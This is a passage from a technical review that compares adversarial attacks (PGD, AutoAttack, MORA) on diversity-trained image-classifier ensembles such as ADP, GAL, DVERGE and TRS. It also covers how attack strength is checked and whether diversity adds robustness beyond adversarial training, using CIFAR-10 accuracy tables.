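| DVERGE | 3 | 92.0 | 47.4 | 44.5 | 30.6 | 25.3 |
| DVERGE | 5 | 92.4 | 55.7 | 54.6 | 43.3 | 39.5 |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.7 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 56.7 | 55.6 |
| TRS | 3 | 70.0 | 19.7 | 14.0 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| TRS | 5 | 69.0 | 23.2 | 15.9 | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| TRS | 8 | 73.0 | 23.6 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 15.6 |

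Under attack, ADP classifies almost no pictures correctly at any ensemble size, which is consistent with the 2020 attack that succeeded on every picture tested. But an eight-member DVERGE ensemble, with a clean accuracy near 92%, still classifies 55.6% of attacked pictures correctly, so not all four defences collapse. Its accuracies under PGD and MORA are less than four points apart, so the 55.6% figure is probably close to the ensemble's true accuracy under attack.

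The comparison includes no ordinary ensemble, so it is harder to tell how much of this comes from diversity training. Yang and colleagues had measured 1.1% for an ensemble of three ordinary networks under PGD at the same limit. With three members, DVERGE's 25.3% is far above that, while ADP and GAL show no gain. There is no such baseline for eight members, and more members should help a little even without special training, so GAL's rise from 0.5% to 27.4% could come partly from the extra networks.

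The nominal figures for DVERGE are 10, 8 and 3 points higher than the accuracies Yang and colleagues published for three, five and eight members. Measured against the published figures, MORA lowered DVERGE's accuracy by 12, 8 and 1 points instead of 22, 16 and 4. The PGD results for three members also differ, at 44.5% in one paper and 37.4% in the other. Either the released networks differ from those in the DVERGE paper or the two groups ran PGD differently. If they ran PGD differently, some of MORA's lead over PGD reflects a weak version of PGD.

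The TRS rows are weak evidence of how well the original TRS ensemble would withstand MORA. *TRS* reports 86.7% clean accuracy for a three-member ensemble and 50.5% under 50-step PGD at 0.01. The retrained version had 70.0% and 14.0%. A stronger attack can't explain a 17-point fall in clean accuracy, so the retraining must have produced much worse networks.

AutoAttack did much better than PGD on most of these ensembles, but even with over three times as many steps as MORA, it left them with up to ten points more accuracy. The gap was largest for GAL with eight members. There, MORA needed 31 steps to do better than PGD and AutoAttack's two gradient losses did in 500. For DVERGE with three members, it needed seven. AutoAttack is a good minimum test for a single adversarially trained network, but these results show that it can overestimate an ensemble's robustness. A year later, in a paper on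 ensemble defences, Deng and Mu still described it as the state-of-the-art attack tool.

### Larger perturbations

A limit of 0.01 allows each pixel value to change by two or three brightness levels out of 255. Yu and colleagues report accuracy at or near 0% for most of the CIFAR-10 ensembles at a limit of 0.02, and a limit of 0.01 was enough to produce the same result on CIFAR-100. Those ensembles can do no better at the usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), which allows larger changes.

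Even before MORA, DVERGE kept little accuracy under attack near the usual perturbation limit. Yang and colleagues measured 10.7% at 0.03 for an ensemble of eight members. DVERGE training therefore seems to have moved many adversarial examples slightly farther from the original inputs, beyond 0.01 but still within the range researchers normally test.

This pattern also explains why the same method can look useful in one table and worthless in another. An eight-member DVERGE ensemble could help somewhat if an application only has to withstand changes of two or three brightness levels, but it would help very little against changes of eight levels.

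### Averaging, voting or adding logits

All four defences originally averaged their members' probabilities. Yu and colleagues also combined the same trained members by majority vote and by summing logits. Votes have no useful gradient, so the attack replaced each vote with a very steep softmax. The first three columns of figures give accuracy under MORA at 0.01. The last two show how many points higher accuracy was under PGD than under MORA.

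| Defence | Members | Averaged | Voting | Logits | PGD gap, averaged | PGD gap, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| ADP | 8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| GAL | 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| GAL | 8 | 27.4 | 20.2 | 30.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| DVERGE | 3 | 25.3 | 22.9 | 36.8 | 19.2 | 1.2 |
| DVERGE | 8 | 55.6 | 46.1 | 60.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| TRS | 3 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 12.1 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
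| TRS | 8 | 15.6 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

For ADP, DVERGE and TRS, adding the members' logits instead of averaging their softmax outputs almost closes the gap between PGD and MORA. This is good evidence that softmax averaging had been hiding gradients. When the ensemble adds logits, each member's gradient enters the sum at full size, however confident the member is. The members are the same in both cases, so differences in their weaknesses can't explain the change.

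GAL is the exception, as its gap stays large with summed logits. This is expected if members' gradients cancel, because summing logits does not prevent cancellation. But AutoAttack, which does not use reweighting, reduced the eight-member GAL ensemble with summed logits to 30.9%, almost the same as MORA's 30.7%. AutoAttack's better step sizes, or its attacks on particular wrong classes, were apparently enough.

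Adding logits also seems to make some ensembles actually more robust. A three-member DVERGE ensemble keeps 36.8% accuracy under attack when it adds logits and 25.3% when it averages probabilities, with almost the same clean accuracy. On the logit version, accuracy under AutoAttack and MORA differs by only about 0.1 percentage points, so a badly run attack probably doesn't explain the gain.

One possible cause is that a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose one member's logit for cat is 10 higher than its logit for dog, while the attack has made the other two members' logits for dog 2 higher than for cat. Averaging the probabilities gives cat 0.41 and dog 0.59, but summing the logits puts cat ahead by 6. One very confident correct member can therefore correct the ensemble that sums logits but not the one that averages probabilities. Summing logits can also let one confident wrong member outweigh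 the correct ones, as in the earlier example, and the balance between the two cases will depend on the members.

Voting was usually the weakest of the three, even though an attacker must fool about half of the members, so the number of members an attack must fool is a poor guide to an ensemble's robustness. Pushing four members just past their decision boundaries may be easier than pushing two far enough to outweigh the rest.

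PGD also overestimated robustness most under voting. With the developers' settings, it left the three-member ADP ensemble with 41.6% accuracy, while MORA left it with 0.3%. With summed logits, the same kind of PGD test left only 3.4%. If Pang and colleagues had summed the logits in 2019, their attack might have exposed most of ADP's weakness.

### Testing the attack itself

MORA's lead over other attacks shows that those attacks missed adversarial examples, but not that MORA finds all of them. Two groups have proposed ways to check an attack without a better one for comparison.

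Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, compute six warning signs from an attack on a given model:

- The gradient is zero, or the computer can't calculate it.
- The loss varies sharply when tiny random changes are made to the picture.
- The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later picture that the model gets right.
- The loss is still improving at the end of the run.
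- The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

The third fault was in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries when they checked.

ADP is the only diversity-trained ensemble in their study. On 100 test pictures, the original ten-step attack left 48% accuracy. It triggered the fourth warning on every picture and the sixth on three of the ten tested for it. Increasing the run to 100 steps reduced accuracy to 0%, and so did Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step sizes. (They give the limit as 0.031, although 48% is what the original settings left at 0.01 in the 2020 attack, so the stated limit may be a mistake.)

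The fourth warning is weaker evidence here than it looks. It measures how much of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps, and it triggers at 1%. In a ten-step run, those are all the steps, so the share is always 100% if the attack made any progress. The warning would have triggered even if the attack had converged after five steps. The fall to 0% shows that it hadn't. The sixth warning triggered because ten steps of 0.003 can move a pixel by at most 0.03, so lifting the limit gave the attack almost no extra room.

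ADP triggered neither of the first two warnings, but this is weak evidence against the claim that its averaged softmax hides gradients, because Pintor and colleagues checked only ten pictures. In the tests of Yu and colleagues, PGD missed adversarial examples that MORA found on about 5.6% of pictures. A random sample of ten would contain none of those pictures 56% of the time. The main problem with ADP's evaluation was an unfinished attack, and hidden gradients probably protected a small remainder of the pictures.

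Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, take a more direct approach. They plant an adversarial example near each picture and check whether the attack finds it:

1. Take a test picture, 999 random pictures well inside the perturbation limit and usually one picture at its edge.
2. Keep the defended network's layers but replace the last one with a new layer that has two classes.
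3. Train the new layer to put the edge picture in one class and all the others in the other class. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this test picture.
4. Run the defence's original attack on the modified network, starting from the test picture.

The edge picture is now an adversarial example, so a good attack should succeed nearly every time. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also try random guessing, because if guesses succeed as often as the attack, the test is too easy to measure the attack's strength.

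The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed Zimmermann and colleagues' test. These included the attack on Verma and Swami's error-correcting ensemble, for which the test used a set of new two-class layers, and the attack on MMC, for which the new layer mapped pictures to two of the class centres. The second result is independent evidence that MMC's original evaluation was too weak. However, Zimmermann and colleagues may have tested a weaker attack than the one behind the published results, because the released MMC code used cross-entropy by default and they tried to change the original code as little as possible.

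EMPIR, the ensemble with members of different numerical precision, passed the planted test when it should have failed. The attack used on it pushed each picture away from the class the ensemble predicted instead of the true class. If the ensemble was already wrong about a picture, the attack could correct the mistake, which raised the measured accuracy. The test couldn't reveal this, because the two-class network is always right about the starting picture. Passing therefore shows that an attack can find adversarial examples, but the attack may still have the wrong goal.

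Neither study covers GAL, DVERGE or TRS. A planted-example test of MORA on the eight-member DVERGE ensemble would be especially informative, because that ensemble keeps the highest accuracy under attack and all the attacks that give similar results on it rely mainly on gradients.

### Attacks since 2022

No later attack seems to have lowered MORA's figures on the same four defences. Newer papers have instead studied other kinds of ensemble.

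Boytsov and colleagues also attacked random ensembles whose members had only ordinary training. To their surprise, standard PGD reduced accuracy to nearly zero without averaging over the random choices. The separately trained members evidently shared enough weaknesses that steps computed on one also worked against the others.

*CARE* (2024) tested ensembles of decision trees, of neural networks and of mixed model types on four security data sets rather than on images. Ensembles helped against some attacks. For example, one attack that always broke a single decision tree succeeded only 50.85% of the time against an ensemble of trees. But two other attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against every ensemble except the one made of neural networks, and attacks designed for the ensembles did even better. The paper concludes that its results don't support the claim that ensembles improve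 robustness.

These studies measure whether one altered picture can defeat a system. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, instead measure how many altered versions of a picture an attacker needs to fool most of a collection of separate models. Their search, which resembles MORA's treatment of fooled members, looks for one perturbation that fools as many models as possible, removes those models, and repeats on the rest. Their score is the number of perturbations divided by the number of models, and a low score means that the models share weaknesses.

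The experiment compared three collections of MNIST classifiers. The first varied only the random starting weights, the second also varied the training data and method, and the third also varied the architecture. Attacking the third took substantially more perturbations than attacking the others at a limit of 0.05, and the third kept its advantage at larger limits. Real differences between models can therefore make one perturbation less effective against all of them.

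Part of that advantage could come from the models being individually harder to fool, because the score takes its maximum of 1 when the attacker can't fool enough of them. A second experiment better separates this effect from that of diversity. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 models from the most varied collection and trained them further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single "teacher" network. The models remained about as easy to fool individually, but the attacker needed far fewer perturbations to fool 85% of them.

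Shared weaknesses are thus real, and training can increase them, which supports the idea behind diversity training. But the score doesn't measure an ensemble's robustness, because these models never combine their outputs. An attacker who needs five perturbations to fool 20 separate models might need only one to change their average output.

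## Comparisons on top of adversarial training

Under suitable attacks, ADP and MMC on their own kept almost no accuracy at the usual perturbation limits. Their developers also made the more modest claim that each method improves a model that already has adversarial training. The gains are only a few percentage points, so whether the claim holds depends on what else differs between the models with and without the method.

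### What a fair comparison needs

The models with and without the added defence need the same total size and the same adversarial training, including the perturbation limit, number of PGD steps and training schedule. An ensemble of eight networks has eight times the weights of one member and takes about eight times as long to train adversarially. Comparing it with a single larger network that has the same total weights and training time would show whether dividing these among members helps. To test whether diversity itself helps, the ensemble should also be compared with one that has the same members but no diversity term.

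The final attack has to be strong, and AutoAttack seems strong enough for adversarially trained ensembles. Yu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained DVERGE ensembles with AutoAttack and with MORA, their own ensemble attack. When the ensembles averaged their members' probabilities, accuracy under the two attacks differed by at most 0.1 points, compared with up to ten points without adversarial training. When the ensembles voted, accuracy was still 1.3 to 1.7 points lower under MORA.

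Clean accuracy matters too, because a model can usually gain robustness by giving some of it up. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained three-member ensembles with two settings of their loss weights. One setting gave 89.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The other gave 85.7% and 51.8%, so changing two weights within one method raised robust accuracy by about five points.

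### ADP and DVERGE

ADP's developers reported that adding it to adversarial training raised an ensemble's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2% under PGD at a limit of 0.02. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the released ensemble at the same limit and measured an accuracy of 1.02%, compared with a published figure they give as 34.0%. Accuracy for the ensemble without adversarial training was 0.00%.

Much of the drop in accuracy again came from running the attack for longer. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 100 steps from each of five starting points, using the original tests' step size of a tenth of the perturbation limit, accuracy fell to 7.27%. The adversarial training also seems to have been weak, since the network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44% accuracy under AutoAttack at a larger limit. A gain of 3.4 points over such a baseline, measured with an attack that was stopped too early, is no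 evidence that adding ADP improves well-executed adversarial training.

DVERGE gives a better test. Yu and colleagues attacked ensembles that combined DVERGE with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.03. The table shows the percentage of pictures classified correctly. The ensembles average probabilities in every column except the last.

| Members | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA | MORA, voting |
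|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.78 | 44.85 | 42.70 | 42.65 | 38.24 |
| 5 | 86.09 | 42.40 | 40.85 | 40.75 | 36.01 |
| 8 | 86.69 | 40.58 | 39.40 | 39.35 | 34.03 |

These ensembles are far more robust at this limit than DVERGE alone. But adding members lowers their robust accuracy, whereas adding members raised robust accuracy without adversarial training.

Yu and colleagues conclude that larger ensembles can harm robustness. But from three members to eight, clean accuracy rose by 2.9 points while robust accuracy fell by 3.3, so the drop may just reflect the usual trade-off between the two. DVERGE itself may cause this, because each member learns from examples made against every other member. In a larger ensemble, those could outweigh the examples that adversarial training relies on, which are made against the member itself. Either way, the results don't show that diversity adds robustness,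 and they include no single network or plain ensemble for comparison.

### iGAT: sharing out the hard examples

Deng and Mu proposed a way to improve an existing ensemble, called interactive global adversarial training (iGAT). It takes a trained ensemble and continues training as follows:

1. Use PGD to make adversarial examples against the whole ensemble.
2. For each example, rank the members by the probability they give the true class.
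3. Give the example to one member, chosen at random with odds that halve at each rank. With eight members, the best-ranked one gets it 50.2% of the time, the next 25.1% and the last 0.4%.
4. When the ensemble is wrong about a picture, also penalise the most confident prediction that any member makes.

Step 3 encourages members to specialise, since each trains mostly on hard images that it already handles better than the others do. Deng and Mu applied iGAT to four kinds of ensemble, each with eight ResNet-20s. The two not yet mentioned are CLDL, which measures diversity in both predictions and gradients, and SoE, which relies on the most confident member. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the members' probabilities averaged.

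| Ensemble | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.53 | 40.36 | 17.37 | 17.88 |
| DVERGE | 39.20 | 39.48 | 17.27 | 18.59 |
| CLDL | 37.04 | 37.14 | 15.52 | 14.36 |
| SoE | 32.68 | 34.50 | 15.90 | 16.16 |

The improvement of up to 17% reported in the paper's abstract is relative. It refers to ADP's rise from 39.63% to 46.27% under 20-step PGD, which is 6.6 points. Under AutoAttack, the average gain is 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100.

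An ablation on the ADP ensemble separates the effect of specialisation from that of extra training. Accuracy under PGD was 46.3% with the full method, 42.6% when examples were assigned at random, and 41.3% when they went mostly to the worst-ranked members. Specialisation seems to add nearly four points under PGD, which is some of the better evidence for differences between members. However, Deng and Mu didn't repeat the ablation with AutoAttack, and ADP was the only one of the four ensembles that gained much on CIFAR-10.

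The method of combining the members' outputs mattered more than iGAT did. Replacing the average of the members' probabilities for each class with the largest one lowered CLDL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.0% to 15.3%.

### Diversity on adversarial examples

Guo and colleagues trained an ensemble of eight ResNet-20s with their version of ADP, which applies the entropy and volume terms to adversarial examples. At a perturbation limit of 0.03, the ensemble kept 47.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 42.2% for an adversarially trained ADP ensemble.

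Most of that 5.7-point lead probably comes from somewhere other than diversity. Guo and colleagues also trained their ensemble without the two terms, so that each member simply learned from adversarial examples made against itself. Under Auto-PGD, the three versions compare as follows:

| Ensemble | Accuracy under Auto-PGD (%) |
|---|---|
| ADP with adversarial training | 44.2 |
| Adversarial training, no diversity terms | 50.8 |
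| Adversarial training, diversity terms on adversarial examples | 52.0 |

The diversity terms add 1.2 points, and 1.4 on MNIST. Both gains are larger than the variation between runs. But the plain adversarially trained ensemble already beats the ADP version by 6.6 points. Either ADP's terms interfered with adversarial training or the two ensembles differed in some other part of their training.

The gain from the diversity terms might be smaller under the full AutoAttack suite, which lowered the complete method's accuracy from 52.0% to 47.9%. The main comparison also omits clean accuracies and a larger single-network baseline.

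### Collaborative training and the plain ensemble

Li and colleagues don't try to make members disagree. They use disagreement to decide which pictures deserve attention. With three members a, b and c, a picture on which b and c disagree is one where a's answer decides the result, so a should train harder on it. The main part of a's extra loss is

exp(μ · |p_b − p_c|) · ‖f_a(x′) − f_a(x)‖²

Here p_b and p_c are the probabilities b and c assign to the true class of the adversarial image x′, and f_a is member a's output. The squared distance penalises any change in a's output between the clean image x and x′. If b and c assign the same probability, the weight is 1. If b assigns 0.8 and c assigns 0.3, then with μ = 5 the weight is e^2.5, or about 12. A similar term on clean images protects clean accuracy.

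With three ResNet-20s, the new method reached 51.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 47.71% for FASTEN, the best of six earlier methods. Using four networks, or three of different depths, raised the new method's accuracy to only about 53%.

The ablation used 20-step PGD:

| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble adversarial training | 85.51 | 56.36 |
| With the squared distance | 83.11 | 59.74 |
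| With the distance weighted by disagreement | 83.98 | 60.48 |
| Full method, with the term on clean pictures | 85.74 | 59.25 |

Weighting by disagreement is the only part that uses differences between members, and it adds 0.7 points without the clean term and 0.8 with it. The plain squared distance adds more than three points and does not require an ensemble.

The first row matters more for the question of diversity, because plain ensemble adversarial training had higher accuracy under PGD (56.4%) than any of the six earlier diversity methods. The best of the six, FASTEN, had 51.4%, while DVERGE had 48.7%, ADP 46.0%, TRS 45.7% and GAL 42.6%. When Li and colleagues added their new terms to each of the six, accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 43.0% to 48.6%, below the 51.75% that the same terms gave without a diversity method.

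Together with the ablation by Guo and colleagues, this makes two separate papers in which an adversarially trained ensemble with no diversity term beat the earlier diversity methods. The comparison isn't clean, because ADP, GAL and TRS used a different optimiser and schedule, and DVERGE trained each member on attacks against that member alone, while the plain ensemble trained on attacks against the average. But a method that added robustness on top of adversarial training should beat the plain ensemble even when their training setups aren't carefully matched.

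There are two reasons to be cautious about the 51.75% figure. First, raising μ improved accuracy under PGD but slightly lowered it under AutoAttack, which suggests some gradient masking. Second, a standard ResNet-20 has only about 0.27 million weights. If Li and colleagues used that design, their three small networks came within two points of a well-known single network with more than fifty times as many weights. Such a result would be remarkable and needs an independent test.

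### How much the baselines vary

The same method gets very different scores in different papers. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies under AutoAttack, at limits between 0.03 and 8/255:

| Method | Yu and colleagues, 8 members | Deng and Mu, 8 members | Guo and colleagues, 8 members | Li and colleagues, 3 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | – | 35.5 | 42.2 | 36.1 |
| GAL | – | 36.8 | 0.0 | 34.7 |
| DVERGE | 39.4 | 39.2 | 1.7 | 44.3 |
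| TRS | – | 9.1 | 32.6 | 39.1 |
| iGAT on ADP | – | 40.4 | 12.1 | – |

Some of the gaps are easy to explain, because Guo and colleagues ran GAL without adversarial training and apparently ran DVERGE with only its own exchange of examples between members. The gaps for TRS and iGAT are harder to explain. The iGAT ensemble scores 28 points lower in a rival paper than in its developers' own, although both used the same number and type of members and nearly the same perturbation limit. AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, so the trained networks must differ a lot.

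A lead of four or five points over a retrained competing method is therefore weak evidence that a defence is better. Ablations within one paper are more informative, and in them diversity adds about one point, apart from iGAT's larger gain under PGD.

None of these four papers compares its ensembles with a larger single network in its main results. Croce and Hein's scores provide rough reference points. A single adversarially trained ResNet-20 scored 34.95%, so ensembles of ResNet-20s that score in the high 30s or 40s probably gain from having several members. An ensemble of five residual networks with added noise and adversarial training, but no diversity term, scored 45.56%, down from a reported 51.48%. This matches most of the diversity-trained ensembles in the table, although the networks and training differ.

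### MMC with adversarial training

MMC's squared distance gave it a good theoretical case for use within adversarial training, and Pang and colleagues tested the combination twice. One version trained on PGD examples aimed at a chosen wrong class and the other on untargeted ones. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies under 50 steps of PGD:

| Training examples | Loss | Clean | Untargeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
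|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Cross-entropy | 83.7 | 47.8 | 69.8 | 16.0 | 31.2 |
| Targeted | MMC | 83.0 | 53.5 | 67.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Untargeted | Cross-entropy | 80.9 | 53.9 | 69.4 | 21.5 | 38.5 |
| Untargeted | MMC | 81.8 | 55.0 | 70.1 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

With untargeted training, the stronger form at the usual limit, MMC gains 1.1 points (55.0% against 53.9%). Its most striking result, an apparent 29-point gain at 16/255 after targeted training, is doubtful because the untargeted attack was probably misdirected on the MMC network, as it had been without adversarial training. An attack that may end in any wrong class should succeed much more often than one aimed at a single class. On the cross-entropy network it does, leaving 16.0% accuracy instead of 31.2%, but on the MMC network it does no better (45.1% against 44.7%, last two columns). Under the targeted attack at 8/255,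 whose objective is sound, MMC is 2.8 points worse than cross-entropy in one version and 0.7 points better in the other.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a released, adversarially trained MMC network and measured 43.48% accuracy, 11.5 points below the reported 55.0%. There is some doubt about which network they tested, because its clean accuracy of 80.89% is closer to the table's cross-entropy row than to its MMC row. The individual attacks suggest that it was MMC. Accuracy was 57.07% when Auto-PGD used a cross-entropy loss and 43.50% when it used a loss based on a ratio of logits. MMC's extreme logits should produce a large gap like this. By comparison, the two figures differ by less than four points for most of the ordinary adversarially trained networks in the same study.

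The effect is even clearer for MMC without adversarial training. On a 110-layer network, accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and 0.00% under Auto-PGD on the logit ratio. The same study also tested whether ordinary PGD on the margin loss would break MMC, which Tramèr and colleagues had left to their readers. The attack did break it, leaving under 2% accuracy at every step size tried, with 100 steps from each of five starts.

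Whether MMC adds anything to adversarial training is unclear, because Croce and Hein didn't test the matching cross-entropy network. Other adversarially trained networks in their study typically scored two to five points below their published figures. A similar drop would leave the cross-entropy network at 49% to 52%, well above MMC's 43.5%. But squared error was 2.9 points ahead in Hu and colleagues' matched test, though they applied it to the network's outputs rather than its hidden features.

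### TRADES and other losses

The most successful change of loss from this period compares the network's answers on a picture and on its neighbours. TRADES minimises

CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

where f gives the class probabilities, CE is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean picture, and the maximum is over all x′ within the perturbation limit. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). Training uses PGD to find the x′ whose prediction differs most from the clean one, then updates the weights to lower the whole sum.

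For the cat photograph from the first section, the network gave cat, dog and frog probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 on the clean picture, and 0.342, 0.564 and 0.093 on the altered one. The clean cross-entropy is 0.17 and the divergence is 0.55. With β = 6, a common choice, the second term contributes 3.3 to the loss and dominates the update. A larger β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

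Croce and Hein tested TRADES and several other changes to adversarial training. Local linearisation penalises a loss that curves sharply near a training picture. The metric-learning method moves the features of altered pictures towards their own class and away from others. MMA training is designed to increase the distance, measured in pixels, from each picture to the decision boundary. Bilateral adversarial training perturbs the labels as well as the pictures. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies at a perturbation size of about 0.031. The third and fourth columns show accuracy against two of AutoAttack's component attacks.

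| Training | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logits ratio | AutoAttack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.08 | 56.43 |
| Local linearisation | 86.28 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 52.84 | 52.81 |
| Metric learning | 86.21 | 49.65 | 47.44 | 47.41 | 50.03 |
| MMC | 80.89 | 57.07 | 43.50 | 43.48 | 55.0 |
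| MMA | 84.36 | 50.12 | 41.74 | 41.44 | 47.18 |
| Bilateral | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 26.93 | 66.9 |

TRADES and the standard method used the same wide 34-layer network, so their nine-point difference isn't due to network size. AutoAttack lowered every published figure in the study except the one for local linearisation. Local linearisation had originally been tested with 180 restarts of a PGD attack, far more than any other defence in the table.

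Bilateral training shows that changing the target can produce very misleading results even within adversarial training. Its reported 66.9% would have been the best result in the table by ten points, but AutoAttack cut it to 26.9%, the worst. As with MMC, the attack on cross-entropy revealed almost none of the weakness. MMA, a milder case, aims directly at the distance in pixels that MMC leaves uncontrolled. It still scored below the standard method, although it used a smaller network.

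Some of the TRADES gain may also come from the training procedure. Adversarial training overfits, and stopping early helps. In a 2020 study of overfitting, a network trained with standard adversarial training reached 53.42%, about the same as TRADES. That network was twice as wide as the TRADES network, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training procedure from the effect of width.

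### Set against more data

Extra training images improved robustness more than any of these losses did. The best CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 was trained with additional unlabelled images and kept 59.53% accuracy under attack, 6.5 points more than TRADES on a slightly smaller network. Pre-training on another data set gave 54.92%. Croce and Hein remark that larger models weren't consistently more robust, and a much deeper network that also used unlabelled images reached only 56.03%. Adversarial training has advanced since then, partly by adding generated images to the training set.

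This fits Pang and colleagues' premise about data, but collecting more images has worked better than packing the existing ones more tightly in feature space.

### The error in AutoAttack itself

When a claimed gain is about one point, small errors in the attack matter. Scionis and colleagues measured attack strength with an index that uses the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation limit. The index takes the area between the clean accuracy and an attack's curve, and divides it by the same area for the best attacks in their pool combined. For limits on each pixel, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.9%.

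The index translates into accuracy. Averaged over all limits, the overestimate is

(1 − index) × (clean accuracy − average accuracy under the best attacks)

For a model with 85% clean accuracy and an average accuracy of 30% along the curve, an index of 99.5% means an overestimate of 0.3 points, and an index of 98.3% means 0.9 points. The overestimate may come partly from the measurement, since Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at only ten limits per model and joined the results with straight lines.

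An error of that size hardly affects the nine-point lead of TRADES or the collapse of bilateral training. But it is close to the 1.2 points that Guo and colleagues measured for their diversity terms, and it may differ between the ensembles being compared. The choice of limit can also matter. When Scionis and colleagues varied it on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places in the ranking.

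## Tests against attackers who cannot see the model

Kariyappa and Qureshi built GAL, and Yang and colleagues built DVERGE, mainly to stop transfer attacks, since many real services keep their models' weights secret. An ensemble that fails against a white-box attack could still be useful if it resists attackers who know less about the model.

### Two ways to attack a hidden model

Query-only attacks, such as Square Attack and the boundary attack, use the target model's outputs to choose each change to an image. Tramèr and colleagues ran the boundary attack on ADP, but they started it from points found with white-box PGD, so their result doesn't show what queries alone could achieve.

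Transfer attacks rely on a substitute model instead, and they work better the more closely its weaknesses match the target's.

Yang and colleagues saw a possible sign of masked gradients in their eight-member ADP ensemble. At a perturbation limit of 0.02, the ensemble was 4.9% accurate under white-box PGD but only 0.4% accurate under transfer attacks.

### GAL's own tests

Kariyappa and Qureshi assumed an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data but not its weights. The target and the attacker's substitute were both ensembles of five networks. They attacked the substitute with five gradient methods, most of which took ten steps or fewer. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-20 ensembles under whichever attack worked best.

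| Training | Clean | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| GAL | 84.0 | 50.0 | 11.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9 | 65.9 | 30.5 |
| Both | 84.7 | 71.3 | 46.3 |

GAL's gain of 41 points at 0.03 is large, but some of it may come from training on noisy pictures. Kariyappa and Qureshi added pictures with random noise to the GAL ensembles' training data, but apparently not to the ordinary ensembles'. Training an ordinary ensemble on the same noisy pictures would have separated the effect of GAL from that of the noise.

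Ensemble adversarial training, an earlier method, trains on one-step FGSM examples generated from a fixed, pretrained network. It gave more protection than GAL and lowered clean accuracy by only one point. The test favours this method because the fixed network had the same architecture as the attacker's substitute. Adding GAL to it raised accuracy under attack by another 5.4 points at 0.03 but lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points.

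### Stronger attackers and better substitutes

Yang and colleagues used a harsher test. Their attacker used three ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight members as substitutes for the target, and made ten adversarial versions of each picture with each ensemble. Some versions came from attacks designed to transfer well, such as one that randomly resizes the picture at every step. A picture counted as correctly classified only if the target classified all 30 versions correctly.

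In a second test, the attacker knew which defence the target used and trained the substitutes with the same method. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, in per cent, for both tests and for white-box PGD.

| Target | Members | 0.01, ordinary substitutes | 0.01, same defence | 0.03, ordinary substitutes | 0.03, same defence | 0.03, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 9.6 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
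| Ordinary | 8 | 9.7 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| ADP | 3 | 20.9 | 34.7 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| ADP | 8 | 21.2 | 32.5 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| GAL | 3 | 76.6 | 67.8 | 39.8 | 13.8 | 0 |
| GAL | 8 | 75.1 | 64.7 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| DVERGE | 3 | 83.2 | 75.4 | 51.0 | 23.8 | 2.2 |
| DVERGE | 8 | 85.2 | 77.7 | 65.0 | 32.0 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 8 | 78.2 | – | 74.9 | – | 48.9 |

For ordinary ensembles, the first test already uses substitutes trained in the same way as the target, so their figures should be compared with DVERGE's "same defence" figures. At 0.01, DVERGE scores 77.7% with eight members and the ordinary ensemble scores 9.7%. At 0.03, the scores are 32.0% and 0%. These are real gains against this attacker, and extra members don't explain them, because going from three to eight did not improve the ordinary ensembles' results.

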